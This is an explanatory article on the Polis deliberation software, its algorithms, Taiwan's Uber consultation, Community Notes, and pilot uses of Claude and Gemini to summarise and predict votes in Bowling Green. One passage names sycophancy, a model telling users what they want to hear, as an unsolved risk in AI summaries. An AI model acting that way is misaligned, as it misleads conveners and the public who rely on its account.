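# Colin Megill, Polis and public input into AI

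## Colin Megill and how Polis works

Colin Megill is a software designer and a co-founder of Polis, open-source software in which participants write short statements, vote on each other's, and see themselves grouped with people who voted as they did. He began the project in 2012 with Christopher Small and Michael Bjorkegren. Governments in Taiwan, Finland, the Netherlands and elsewhere have since used Polis to consult citizens. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic used it to ask about a thousand Americans what principles should guide a language model, an AI system trained on text that can summarise, sort and write it. Megill argues that such software can extend deliberation from a room of people to thousands or millions. How far it does so depends heavily on what happens to the votes afterwards.

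### Origins and design

Megill studied international relations. As a student at the University of Connecticut, he became interested in collective decision-making, partly because the standard models of it alienated him, according to NetDem's *Innovating Democracy with Colin Megill* (2019). The Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street gave him a more specific problem, which he summed up as "You can't write a constitution on Twitter". Both movements had used the internet to bring out crowds, but neither had a good way to work out online what the crowd wanted.

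In Seattle he met Bjorkegren, a former Amazon developer. They then recruited Small, an analyst at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, who helped them find and implement the algorithms. Polis was a self-funded company when Megill described it to GeekWire in April 2014. He had conceived it as a tool for political leaders, but its first users worked in data science and market research or wanted a replacement for comment threads. By Megill's account, the company released the code as open source in 2016, at a summit in Taiwan of the civic technology community g0v (pronounced "gov zero"). The Computational Democracy Project, the US nonprofit that now maintains Polis, was founded in 2018, and Megill moved from chief executive of the company to the nonprofit's board. He has also designed tools for biologists, including Nextstrain, which maps the evolution of viruses from their genomes. Designing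 them involves a similar technical problem to Polis, turning a very wide table of data into a picture that people can explore.

The most unusual feature of Polis is that participants cannot reply to each other. A participant sees one statement at a time, at most 140 characters long, and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Anyone with something to add writes a new statement that has to make sense by itself. In Polis' *Motivation*, an undated page of design notes, the team explains that threads become tangled and intimidate people who arrive late. Replies also help trolls, who need answers to carry on.

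The drawback is that participants cannot ask what someone meant, or give a reason and hear it challenged. In *Computing consensus*, the linguistic anthropologist Connor (2026) argues that Polis therefore replaces consensus reached through talk with a pattern found by computation. She reports that a Dutch civic association gave up Polis after one trial because its leader saw no substantive connection between the statements the software presented as consensus. That is one organiser's experience, but it follows from the design, because the software analyses only votes, not the wording of statements. The team chose this design partly so that Polis would work in any language. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* lists as an open question whether Polis is a tool for surveying a population or for developing consensus.

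Megill's second design principle is that participants should write the questions. In an ordinary poll, the pollster decides which issues matter before anyone answers, whereas in Polis participants write most of the statements. *Polis* (2021), a paper on the method that Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues wrote with Megill, describes the aim as shifting agenda-setting power from the people who run a consultation to those who take part. The convener, who runs the conversation, still keeps much of that power. It sets the question, invites people, removes statements, and writes seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on.

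Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (August 2026) examined the convener's role in practice, using public data from 271 Polis conversations. He analysed the 119 that had clean records and at least 100 participants. The median convener wrote 23 seed statements before opening the conversation, and in the median conversation these made up 17.6% of all statements at the end. Only 15.8% of participants wrote any statements. Conveners also rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted across the whole collection. Rejected statements that had already received votes had drawn more passes than comparable statements, but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that conveners mostly removed unclear or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular opinions, although the comparison excludes statements rejected before anyone voted. Gelauff found the conversations by searching the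 web, and a single Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119, so his percentages may not represent Polis use in general.

The third principle is to show people the groups they form. The designers did not want upvotes and downvotes to cancel out, because 200 of each would give a score of zero and hide the disagreement. So they kept the two sides visible, first as separate counts and later as opinion groups, clusters of participants who voted alike. Small and colleagues trace part of this idea to nonviolent communication, Marshall Rosenberg's method for handling conflict. They hypothesized that people who see their own group and what it has in common with others would make progress on issues that had been stuck.

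### From votes to opinion groups

The software starts with a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records an agree vote as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells stay empty because few people vote on every statement in a large conversation. In the conversations that Gelauff classed as open-ended, where new statements kept coming in, the median participant voted on 15% of the statements available.

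The software can't do geometry on a table with empty cells, so it fills each one with the average of the votes that the statement did receive. If 60 people agreed with a statement, 30 disagreed and 10 passed, the average is +0.3, and everyone who never saw the statement gets +0.3 in that column. The row for somebody who voted only two or three times would be almost all averages, which would put them in the middle of the map. The software therefore leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes, a threshold that Small and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. The code makes exceptions for people who have voted on every statement available and for very small conversations. The rule can still exclude many people, since a quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session and few came back for a second.

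Each remaining participant is now a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are statements. Principal components analysis reduces these to two. It finds the direction along which participants' votes vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and plots everyone on those two axes. Two people who voted alike end up close together. In the Taiwanese consultation on Uber, the first axis captured 22% of the variance in the votes and the second 6.2%, so the map, and the groups the software based on it, left out more than 70% of the variation.

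People with few votes still sit too near the centre at this stage, so the software moves them outwards. It multiplies each participant's position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the participant voted on. Someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements moves to twice their original distance from the centre.

The last step is k-means clustering. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle. Polis does this for two, three, four and five groups and selects the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group. A new number has to score best four times in a row before the display changes, so that it does not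 flicker as votes arrive. The software then picks out the statements that best characterise each group by comparing how likely the group's members are to cast a given vote with how likely everyone else is.

Conveners and journalists often lead with the result of this step, reporting that the public split into two or three camps. Gelauff's study gives reason for caution, because he could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported data. This is mainly because of how Polis updates. Each calculation starts from the axes, centres and group count of the previous one, so the result depends on the order in which votes came in and when the software processed them, but the export preserves only the final state. Chance in the starting position was not the problem. When he ran the calculation from six random starting points in each of 180 conversations, the results were identical in 97.8% of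 cases.

Gelauff could still recompute the number of groups from the final votes, without the history. His number matched the reported one in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Polis had reported five groups in 3 conversations, and he found five in 12. He does not argue that his numbers are more correct, and choosing the number of clusters is hard in any k-means analysis. But a count that changes in more than a third of cases when the same votes are processed all at once is weak evidence about how a public divides. The candidate range also begins at two, so the calculation splits participants into at least two groups even where they largely agree. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis once voting has closed.

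### The consensus score

Polis uses the groups to decide what counts as common ground. For each group it estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement, and it multiplies these probabilities together:

consensus score = product over all groups of (1 + agrees in the group) / (2 + votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when a group has not voted, and they hardly matter once there are many votes. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. Small and colleagues call the measure group-aware consensus, but it is more commonly called group-informed consensus. Participedia's *Polis* (2023) describes it as the core metric of the system.

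Suppose that the software has found one group of 900 people and another of 100, and that everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agrees in group of 900 | Agrees in group of 100 | Overall support | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 890 | 10 | 90% | (891/902) × (11/102) ≈ 0.11 |
| Statement Y | 630 | 70 | 70% | (631/902) × (71/102) ≈ 0.49 |

X easily wins a simple count. But Y ranks far above X on the consensus score, because seven in ten people in each group support Y, while only one in ten people in the smaller group supports X. The designers wanted to protect minorities in this way, so that a large group could not push a statement to the top of the list by numbers alone.

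The drawback is that a small group can block a statement. If all 100 members of the smaller group reject it, their factor is 1/102, and the score stays below 0.01 even if all 900 other people agree. The formula does not weight groups by size, so 100 people count as much as 900. Whether that is fair depends on who the 100 are. They may be taxi drivers whose living is at stake, or an organised bloc that has voted the same way on purpose.

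It also depends on whether the software recognises them as a group, so the problem with the clustering matters here too. If the algorithm had found three groups instead of two, with 70% support for Y in each, Y would have scored about 0.34 on the same votes. More importantly, a minority that the algorithm merges into a larger group loses its separate factor, and with it most of its power to lower a statement's score.

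### Which statements people see

Since most people vote on only some of the statements, the rule that decides which one comes next has a large influence on what gets tested. Polis calls this routing. A statement's chance of coming up next for a participant is proportional to its priority:

priority = [ a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5)) ]²

Here S is the number of votes the statement has received, a is the smoothed share of agrees, (agrees + 1)/(S + 2), and p is the same for passes. E is extremity, the distance from the centre of the map to where it would place a person who had agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else. It is large for statements that separate the groups. The last factor favours new statements. It equals 9 for a statement without votes, 3 after ten votes and 2 after fifteen, then approaches 1.

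The formula therefore favors statements that are new, that tell people apart or that people agree with, and it holds back those that people pass on. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* describes it in much the same way and mentions a worry that participants may pass on expert statements because the language is technical. A statement that gets a few early passes can go unseen for a long time.

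Agreement affects routing much more than The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* suggests, since the *FAQ* explains routing by divisiveness alone. If two statements have ten votes each and the same extremity, a is 11/12 for one that all ten people agreed with and 1/12 for one that all ten disagreed with. After squaring, the first has 121 times the priority of the second, as Gelauff points out, and at thirty votes the ratio is 961. A divisive statement can still overtake a popular one. At thirty votes, a statement that splits people evenly needs a value of 1 + E about twice that of a statement with unanimous support. A statement that nearly everyone rejects gets no such boost, although knowing what people agree in rejecting can be as useful to a government as knowing what they want.

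This tilt may make Polis conversations look more harmonious than they are. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Routing could contribute to that by showing agreeable statements more often, but people may also prefer to write statements that others will agree with. His data do not separate the two explanations.

A bug may help researchers separate them. Between March 2025 and July 2026, it caused Polis to ignore the formula and give all statements the same priority. Comparing conversations from that period with earlier ones would be a natural experiment, if researchers can establish which conversations the bug affected. Polis also gave all statements the same priority until January 2018, because the formula was not yet in use, so the Uber consultation in Taiwan ran without it.

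The bug also bears on a claim Megill has made for open-source software in democracy. People Powered's *Transparency and explainability* cites Polis as a good example of an explainable platform and quotes him as saying, "we own the attention mechanism all the way to the last line of code". The code was public, which allowed Gelauff to see what had gone wrong. But publishing the code did not ensure that anyone would check it, and for about sixteen months participants were not getting what the published formula described.

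### Limits of the method

Conveners seldom read every statement, so in practice they rely on the short selection in the Polis report. In *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, a master's thesis at MIT, Venkat (2024) compared this summary, which is based on clustering, with two alternatives in a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. One alternative drew on computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective result, and was designed to cover all perspectives. The other drew on abstract argumentation theory and was designed to keep the statements within each perspective from contradicting one another. Participants judged how well each summary represented their concerns, and they consistently rated the social-choice summary above the Polis one. Feeling represented is only one measure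 of a good summary, and Venkat notes that the social-choice algorithm needs more theoretical work before it is suitable for real consultations.

The Polis team had acknowledged several weaknesses long before these tests. Small and colleagues described both their treatment of missing votes and their routing formula as somewhat ad hoc. The correction for missing votes pushes infrequent voters outwards, on the assumption that their first votes are typical of the rest. They observed that routing tends to show the most divisive statements first, so the correction can push people too far. They had also found a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as if participants had voted on them, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations. The bonus for new statements fades at the same speed whether a conversation has fifty statements or five thousand, which they thought was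 probably wrong.

The method also needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements. It works badly for narrow yes-or-no questions and ranks priorities poorly, because a vote records whether someone agrees, not how much they care. People who come early never see later statements unless they return, and early statements collect more votes. Gelauff's figures suggest that few people return, since only about 8.5% of participants came back for a second session, although people who returned on another device would have counted as new. Light moderation improves a conversation but can bias it, and the authors admitted that the system relies on benevolent moderators.

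Megill and his colleagues also reported that younger and more educated participants tended to enjoy the full map of opinion groups, while it put others off. Conveners can replace the map with a simpler view or switch it off, and some do so because seeing the results might influence how people vote. As of 2021 no study had measured how the map affects people's behaviour. The team's starting hypothesis, that showing groups their common ground helps to move a deadlocked issue, therefore rested on experience in particular consultations rather than on a controlled test.

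## Taiwan's Uber consultation and the influence of Polis on Community Notes

Polis reached Taiwan partly by luck. Megill had posted a notice about Polis on Poplus, a network for people who build civic software, asking whether anyone wanted to work with it. He told NetDem he was "just shooting in the dark". Chia-Liang Kao, a co-founder of g0v, saw the notice and put the Polis team in touch with Audrey Tang, a programmer in the same community who became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016.

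The government wanted such a tool because of the Sunflower Movement. In 2014 students and activists occupied government buildings for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China, and g0v volunteers played a leading role. That December Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio, went to a g0v hackathon and asked volunteers to build a platform where the whole nation could deliberate about policy, according to Participedia. They built vTaiwan, and volunteers still run it.

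A vTaiwan case has four stages, which vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) calls proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. The organisers first choose an issue and publish background material about it. The public then writes and votes on statements in Polis. Next, officials, companies, experts and campaigners discuss the results at a meeting that anyone can watch online. If their views converge, officials write a draft rule or bill. A vTaiwan slide deck describes this sequence as the ideal case and allows steps to be repeated.

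Tang explained that vTaiwan's legitimacy had depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing to form a working group, and that this did not work for Uber. The conveners therefore tried a revised sequence that began with a large Polis conversation. On the consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), the organisers promised participants only that they would ask the transport ministry to respond and then decide whether to open the next stage.

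### What the Uber vote found

Voting ran from 15 July to 14 August 2015. The question was whether UberX, in which drivers carry passengers in their own cars, had to follow the same laws as taxis and rental cars. The conveners invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and paid for Facebook posts to reach people of different regions and genders. In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng reanalysed the daily data and counted 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per person. About 100 of the participants wrote the statements, according to Small and colleagues. Moderators removed half of the statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The published analysis covered the other 98 statements and the 1,238 people who met the seven-vote threshold.

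The software found two opinion groups, one for Uber and one against. The first axis of the map separated these positions and accounted for 22% of the variance. The second accounted for 6.2%, and mostly reflected attitudes to regulation and had little to do with whether people liked Uber. Small and colleagues attribute the steep drop to broad support for regulation, since questions people agree on produce little variance.

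The same subject could divide the groups or unite them, depending on the wording:

| Subject | Divided the groups | United the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Taxis | Taxi drivers have bad manners | Taxi service should improve |
| Regulation | Uber is already sufficiently regulated | Regulation should be fair, and drivers need liability insurance |
| Safety | Uber drivers drive more safely | Safety is a top priority |

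Small and colleagues regard this as a strength of open-ended statements, because a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed it. But the statements in the right-hand column are also harder to disagree with. Almost everyone wanted fair regulation, while the main dispute, over whether Uber was a taxi company, remained unresolved.

According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), members of the two groups began to write about rider safety and liability insurance to win votes from the other side, and refined their statements until seven had almost universal approval. Moats and Tseng's data show, however, that a moderator had entered ten seed statements on 30 June, two weeks before voting opened. These included proposals that Uber drivers should have insurance, that Uber should pay tax where it operates, and that drivers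 should be free to work for several companies. The last is very close to one of the seven consensus statements. Participants did not have to discover these ideas, but the vote was still informative to the government because either group could have rejected them.

Participants wrote some of the popular statements themselves. One, by Irvin Chen, urged the government to use Uber's arrival to bring taxis up to the same quality. It drew 95% agreement, according to extracts from Tang's account collected in Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*

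Moats and Tseng also doubt that there were two camps. Polis sorted participants into four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two by the third. Blunt statements about whether Uber was better than a taxi became common only after that, so seeing two groups on the screen may have encouraged people to take sides. The yes-or-no question could have had the same effect. Moats and Tseng say they cannot tell whether the display caused the polarisation or reflected it. Their map shows a spectrum: many people in the "anti-Uber" group approved of Uber's low prices, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted it to carry insurance and obey local rules. However, they plotted only agree votes, which would make the two sides look closer than they were.

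### What happened to Uber

On 27 August 2015 officials from the transport, finance and economic ministries met Uber, the fleet operator Taiwan Taxi, the Taipei Taxi Commercial Association and several academics, while nearly 200 people watched online. A transcript at archive.tw (2015) shows that the broad support for regulation had settled little. A transport official, who spoke first, argued that Taiwan's taxi licences were already suitable regulation. Uber's representatives then pointed out that 80 to 90% of participants wanted new regulations, and took this as support for a legal category separate from taxis.

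The agreement on insurance had more effect because it gave people a specific demand to press. In its slides, Uber promised NT$20 million of cover for passengers. When a critic asked which company had issued the policy, Uber's representative described a global policy that would pay out if a driver's own insurance was not enough, but did not name the insurer. Uber's lawyer then agreed to give the policy to Tsai's office. Tsai ended the meeting by asking Uber to disclose its income in Taiwan and to say whether it would accept responsibility in disputes.

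In a talk also published by archive.tw, Tang later described the result as a series of concessions: Uber would provide its insurance terms, the taxi fleet would introduce a better class of taxi if it could vary its prices, and the transport minister agreed to let it. In the 2015 transcript, Taiwan Taxi makes that offer but the officials present do not accept it, though they may have done so afterwards. One of the officials had said earlier that evening that the government was already discussing higher-grade taxis, so the consultation may deserve less credit for the idea than it usually gets.

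The reform came in October 2016, when the ministry published rules for "diversified taxis", which passengers book by phone or online instead of hailing in the street (Taipei Times, 2016). Tang adds that taxis no longer had to be yellow and could charge more when demand was high, and that care workers in rural areas could form cooperatives under the same law. These changes match the consensus on better taxis fairly well.

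Getting Uber to comply took much longer. In December 2016, more than fifteen months after the lawyer's promise, a ministry official told the Taipei Times (2016) that the ministry had not seen the details of the insurance. That month the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport to NT$25 million, the highest in the world, according to Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). The higher fines began on 6 January 2017. They totalled more than NT$1 billion in just under a month, and Uber suspended its service on 10 February, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Runs Out of Gas in Taiwan* (2017).

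Uber returned in April 2017 by working with licensed rental car companies, Fortune (2017) reported. The ministry blocked this arrangement in 2019 with a rule known as the "Uber clause". It requires rental firms to charge by the hour or the day, according to the Taipei Times (2019). Uber (2019) complained that the ministry had ignored 7,000 public comments on the rule. That October, just before fines were due to start, the company announced it would work with taxi fleets instead, Taiwan News reported.

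Tang has said that Uber became a taxi company in Taiwan "not because we forced them to" but because social norms expected it. This is hard to accept, because it took four years, heavy fines and the 2019 rule to bring Uber into the taxi system. Public agreement may have helped to build the cross-party support for the fines, but Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped to start vTaiwan, told AmCham Taiwan that pressure from taxi dispatch companies forced the government to act. The consultation did give officials a clear list of demands with support on both sides, and the list outlasted a change of government.

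### The claim that 80% of cases led to action

Supporters of Polis often point to vTaiwan's broader record, saying that it dealt with 26 issues and that 80% of them led to government action. The figure comes from vTaiwan's own website, where MIT Technology Review found it in August 2018 with the wording "decisive government action". The website later listed more than 28 cases and kept the 80% figure. *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter in *Plurality*, a book Tang co-wrote, makes the stronger claim that 80% of 28 issues led to "legislative action".

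Eighty per cent of 26 is about 21 cases, but vTaiwan does not say which ones or define "action". The case of online alcohol sales shows how much the definition matters. Talks had been stuck for years when about 450 people took up the question on vTaiwan in March 2016. Within weeks they recommended payment by credit card only and collection at convenience stores, where staff could check a buyer's age. Megill said the deadlock "resolved itself almost immediately" because the two sides had never engaged with each other's ideas. By late April the government had sent parliament a draft bill containing the recommendations. Then a new administration took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law.

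The alcohol sales consultation was a success only if sending a bill to parliament counts as action, because the law did not change. vTaiwan helped to pass a law that lets financial companies run small experiments outside the normal rules, which would count under either definition. Until somebody publishes the list, the 80% is evidence only that officials usually did something with the results.

### Weak powers and declining use

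Hsu called vTaiwan "a tiger without teeth", because the government does not have to act on its results. Kao warned that if officials ignored recommendations, the process could become "openwashing", a pretence of transparency. Asked whether the government must consider vTaiwan's proposals, a volunteer replies in an undated document on g0v's shared pages, "Officially we have no propositions". Because the results aren't binding, a ministry risks little by agreeing to take part, but the outcome depends on politicians' goodwill. Karen Yu, a legislator from the governing party, told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that vTaiwan was not a huge priority and had at times nearly ended.

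The participants also chose themselves. According to the same g0v document, most had a degree or were studying for one. The Uber page addressed this objection in advance by telling people that the system was looking for different groups and shared opinions, and was not a head count. That defence is reasonable as long as nobody treats the percentages as public opinion. Small and colleagues come close to doing so when they write that the Uber conversation had as many participants as traditional polls, or more. A large self-selected sample can still be unrepresentative. In its own analysis of the vote, Uber noted that 81% of people who had used its service agreed with a statement about its safety, against 34% of those who had not, so the overall figure depended heavily on how many Uber customers took part.

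Use of vTaiwan has also fallen. It reported a total of 26 cases in August 2018 and "more than 28" in December 2023, so it handled most of them in its first three or four years. In March 2024 volunteers in the g0v (2024) chat discussed whether to ask for changes to a draft passage for the Plurality book about the intensive effort involved and the lack of a mandate for the government to respond. The volunteers were still meeting regularly and planned to take up Taiwan's proposed AI law and its guidelines on generative AI.

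Tang's answer to the problem of power was Join, a petition platform inside the government, which Tang described as basically the same process with senior civil servants in place of g0v volunteers. If a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, an agency that has agreed to take part must accept or reject it point by point and explain why. By 2018 Join had nearly five million users, who were older and less technical than the 200,000 people who had ever taken part in vTaiwan. One petition asked for caning as punishment for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. More than 10,000 people voted in the Polis conversation about it, and the statements that united them were about prevention, such as alcohol locks in cars. Join's replies are not binding either, but they give petitioners an official answer with reasons, which vTaiwan could not guarantee.

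Join is still the government's petition platform, and vTaiwan is still a volunteer project without formal powers. Tang continues to promote Taiwan's experience abroad, most recently at a government technology congress in Madrid in May 2026, which GovInsider covered in *Taiwan’s first digital minister on building a trustworthy public system* (2026).

### Community Notes

The idea of rewarding agreement across a divide has reached far more people through Twitter, now X, than through Taiwan. In 2021 Twitter launched Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes. *Community-Based Fact-Checking on Twitter's Birdwatch Platform* (2021) describes how users can add context to a misleading post by writing a short note with links to sources. Other users rate whether the note is helpful. A simple majority would let the larger political side decide which notes appear, so Twitter used bridging-based ranking,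 which favours content approved by people who usually disagree with each other.

The model predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software uses only the ratings, with no data on anyone's politics, and searches for the values that best reproduce those ratings. People who repeatedly rate the same notes as helpful end up with similar viewpoint scores. The fitting procedure penalises large values for general appeal more heavily than large values for viewpoint, so it attributes a note's popularity to shared viewpoint where possible. The rest counts as general appeal, and a note appears under the post only if its general appeal score is high enough.

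Suppose that 90% of raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 10% have a viewpoint of +1. If 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller group find a note helpful, 82% of all raters like it. Leaving aside the penalty and the raters' generosity, the model scores the note's appeal at 50%, halfway between the two groups' rates. A note that 75% of each group finds helpful scores 75%, so it ranks higher even though fewer raters liked it.

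Polis would put these two notes in the same order, but it does so by dividing people into groups and multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. Two people with almost identical votes can therefore end up in different groups. Community Notes places viewpoints on a continuous scale, which would suit the Uber data, where Moats and Tseng saw a spectrum. However, the original Birdwatch model had only one such scale, so a minority that differed from everyone else on some other question had no separate influence, whereas in Polis any group that the software detects can lower a statement's score.

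How much Birdwatch took from Polis is uncertain. Wired reported in 2022 that Polis had influenced the project, which is chronologically possible, since vTaiwan had been using Polis for more than five years when Birdwatch launched. But the acknowledgements in *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that presents the system, list Twitter's engineers, an advisory board of five academics, the sociologist Christopher Bail and advisers from the University of Chicago, but not Megill or his co-founders. This omission does not rule out influence, since acknowledgements record who helped with a paper. The two systems may also be similar because both draw on older recommendation methods. Small and colleagues place Polis in the same class of methods that Netflix uses to match viewers with films, and the Birdwatch model is a variant of a standard technique for such recommendations. Two teams that started from those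 methods and wanted to reward agreement between opponents could have arrived at similar systems independently.

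## Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the use of language models in Polis

In February 2018 the Bowling Green Daily News and the American Assembly, a policy institute at Columbia University, opened a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, a Kentucky city of about 65,000 people. Megill and his colleagues later used data from the conversation in the first published experiments with language models in Polis. In 2025 the surrounding county held a much larger conversation, and a language model helped prepare a real plan.

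### The 2018 conversation

Over 11 days, 2,026 people cast 225,460 votes on 609 statements, according to the Bowling Green Daily News' *Civic Assembly reveals consensus on many issues* (2018). About one participant in five wrote a statement. The organisers then held a public meeting and a workshop.

*The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* describes how residents raised immigration and LGBTQ rights but mostly wanted to discuss uncontroversial topics. Only 2 to 3% of voters disagreed with statements about improving traffic flow or making cable prices more competitive. Joe Karaganis of the American Assembly thought the exercise could become an experiment in depolarisation. To test that, the organisers would have had to measure how participants felt about their opponents before and after the exercise, which votes on cable prices don't do.

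The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization* makes the stronger claim that residents used the results to hold officials accountable, but it gives no example. The newspaper's account of the final results, published six months after the vote, mentions no decision by the city or county.

### What Claude could do with the statements

Turning a finished conversation into a useful report takes dozens of hours of expert analysis. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov et al., 2023) describes a series of pilot experiments with Claude, Anthropic's language model, aimed at reducing this work. Megill was one of the paper's nine authors, and two others, Esin Durmus and Deep Ganguli, worked at Anthropic.

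The simplest task was to sort statements into topics. Claude put a request for a stoplight at a busy junction under roads, infrastructure and traffic, and a call to support medical cannabis under marijuana and drug policy. Some labels were odd, such as "voters' guide", which it gave along with "business" to a statement about incentives for small local businesses. Anyone who reads the statement will notice a mistake like that. The choice of where to divide topics is less visible, and it can affect what a reader takes away from the whole conversation.

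The amount of text Claude could read at once made a large difference to its summaries. The team found that summarizing all the statements in a single pass gave more insight than summarizing them in batches. One likely reason is that splitting the text can hide patterns. If ten complaints about flooding fall into ten different batches, the model may leave flooding out of every summary.

Small and colleagues saw summaries as one of the most promising uses of language models in Polis, but they insisted that people check them. A checker can compare a suspicious claim with the statements it is supposed to rest on. But noticing that the model has left something out requires knowing the other statements too, and reading them all brings back much of the work the model was meant to save.

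*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a chapter on AI in deliberation, lists invented claims, reinforced bias and sycophancy among the problems still to be solved. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It would be a particular problem if the convener, who often has an interest in the result, also wrote the instructions for the summary. The chapter also finds an important benefit in simplifying official language, which can help migrants, older people and people with cognitive disabilities to take part. In Polis, simpler wording might lead people to pass on fewer technical statements, as long as it keeps the original meaning.

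Claude also drafted new statements intended to win agreement from opposing groups. Participants did not evaluate the drafts, so the experiment showed only that Claude could write plausible compromises. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tested a similar idea on people. Their 2024 paper in *Science* described the Habermas Machine, which writes a joint statement for a small group, takes criticism from its members and revises the text. Participants in Britain preferred its statements to those of human mediators slightly more often than not. Polis would make such a test easy, because a convener can enter a draft as an ordinary statement for people to vote on.

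According to the 2023 paper, moderators should remove only abuse. Conveners have usually removed much more, both in the Uber consultation and in the conversations Gelauff studied. A language model that learned from their decisions would make it easier for conveners to control the agenda, which is the opposite of what Polis is for.

### Simulated participants

Two further experiments raised the possibility that a model could vote in place of people. Such a model could be useful because participants in the 2018 data cast only about 18% of possible votes. A good prediction of the rest would show how the whole group might have voted on every statement.

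When Claude predicted votes, its estimates were almost perfectly calibrated: among the votes to which it gave an 80% chance of agreement, about 80% were agrees. But a convener would need more than calibration. If 70% of all votes in a conversation were agrees, a program that answered "70%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would not distinguish popular statements from unpopular ones, or one participant from another.

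The team also had Claude cast its own votes, which were closer to those of the more progressive opinion group (p = 0.000186). If Claude had been equally close to both groups, a difference this large would have appeared by chance about twice in 10,000 attempts. The p-value doesn't measure how strongly Claude leaned. The result doesn't prove that Claude's summaries favoured one side, but it gives conveners a reason to check, because the same model also sorts and summarises. Later models may lean differently, so conveners would have to repeat the test on the model they use.

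Small and colleagues conclude that simulated participants must never replace real ones. An opponent could reply that the people who join a Polis conversation are a poor sample, and that a well-calibrated model might represent the absent majority better than those participants do. Polis already fills in missing votes with averages, which is a crude form of prediction.

But Polis uses those averages only to draw the map and find the opinion groups. Its consensus scores count only votes that people cast. If a convener counted predicted votes as support, the only way to find the errors would be to ask the people whose votes were predicted, which would make the predictions unnecessary. In 2018, 403 participants also wrote statements, and a model that predicts reactions to existing statements would not identify problems that only residents know about.

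Studies of simulated people give further reasons for caution. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested four language models in studies with 3,200 people. Models that spoke as members of a social group often misrepresented the group and made its members sound more alike than they were. Hiding differences within a group would be especially harmful in Polis, which is meant to find out how people differ. Taubenfeld and colleagues found in 2024 that models playing opponents in political debates drifted towards their own biases, even when told to argue from another position. Newer models may do better on both tests, but Megill and his co-authors' objection would still apply to an accurate model, because it concerns who is entitled to take part.

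### The 2025 consultation

Warren County, which contains Bowling Green, has about 150,000 residents and expects 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, its elected chief executive, responded with a planning project called BG 2050. It began in 2023 with a workshop for more than 40 local leaders, according to the BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). Sam Ford, who had helped run the 2018 conversation, co-led the workshop. His strategy firm, Innovation Engine, later organised the public consultation, "What Could BG Be?".

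The firm worked with the county, Google's technology incubator Jigsaw and the Computational Democracy Project. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, they used a website to ask anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years, according to Apolitical, a learning network for public servants. Innovation Engine's public report, *We Asked. You answered*, credits the Computational Democracy Project, a nonprofit, as a partner and as the developer of Polis, but does not mention Megill.

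| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,026 | 7,890 |
| Statements | 609 | 3,940 |
| Votes | 225,460 | 1,034,868 |
| Average votes per participant | 111 | 131 |
| Share of possible votes cast | 18% | 3% |

PBS put turnout at about 10% of Bowling Green's residents, but the consultation covered the whole county, and the 7,890 participants were about 5% of its population. That is still far more people than attend the county's public meetings and hearings, which draw fewer than 200, according to County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*. The average participant also cast slightly more votes than in 2018. But there were so many more statements that the average participant voted on only one in thirty, which makes any opinion groups in the data less reliable than those of 2018.

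Jigsaw's main contribution was Sensemaker, a tool that uses Google's Gemini models. It sorted the statements into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics, measured agreement, and wrote summaries for the public report. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* promotes this as work done "in minutes rather than months", while Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* puts the time saved at 28 days. Both are Google's own estimates. Google found that 83% of the residents it surveyed expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan, but this measures their confidence in the report, not its accuracy.

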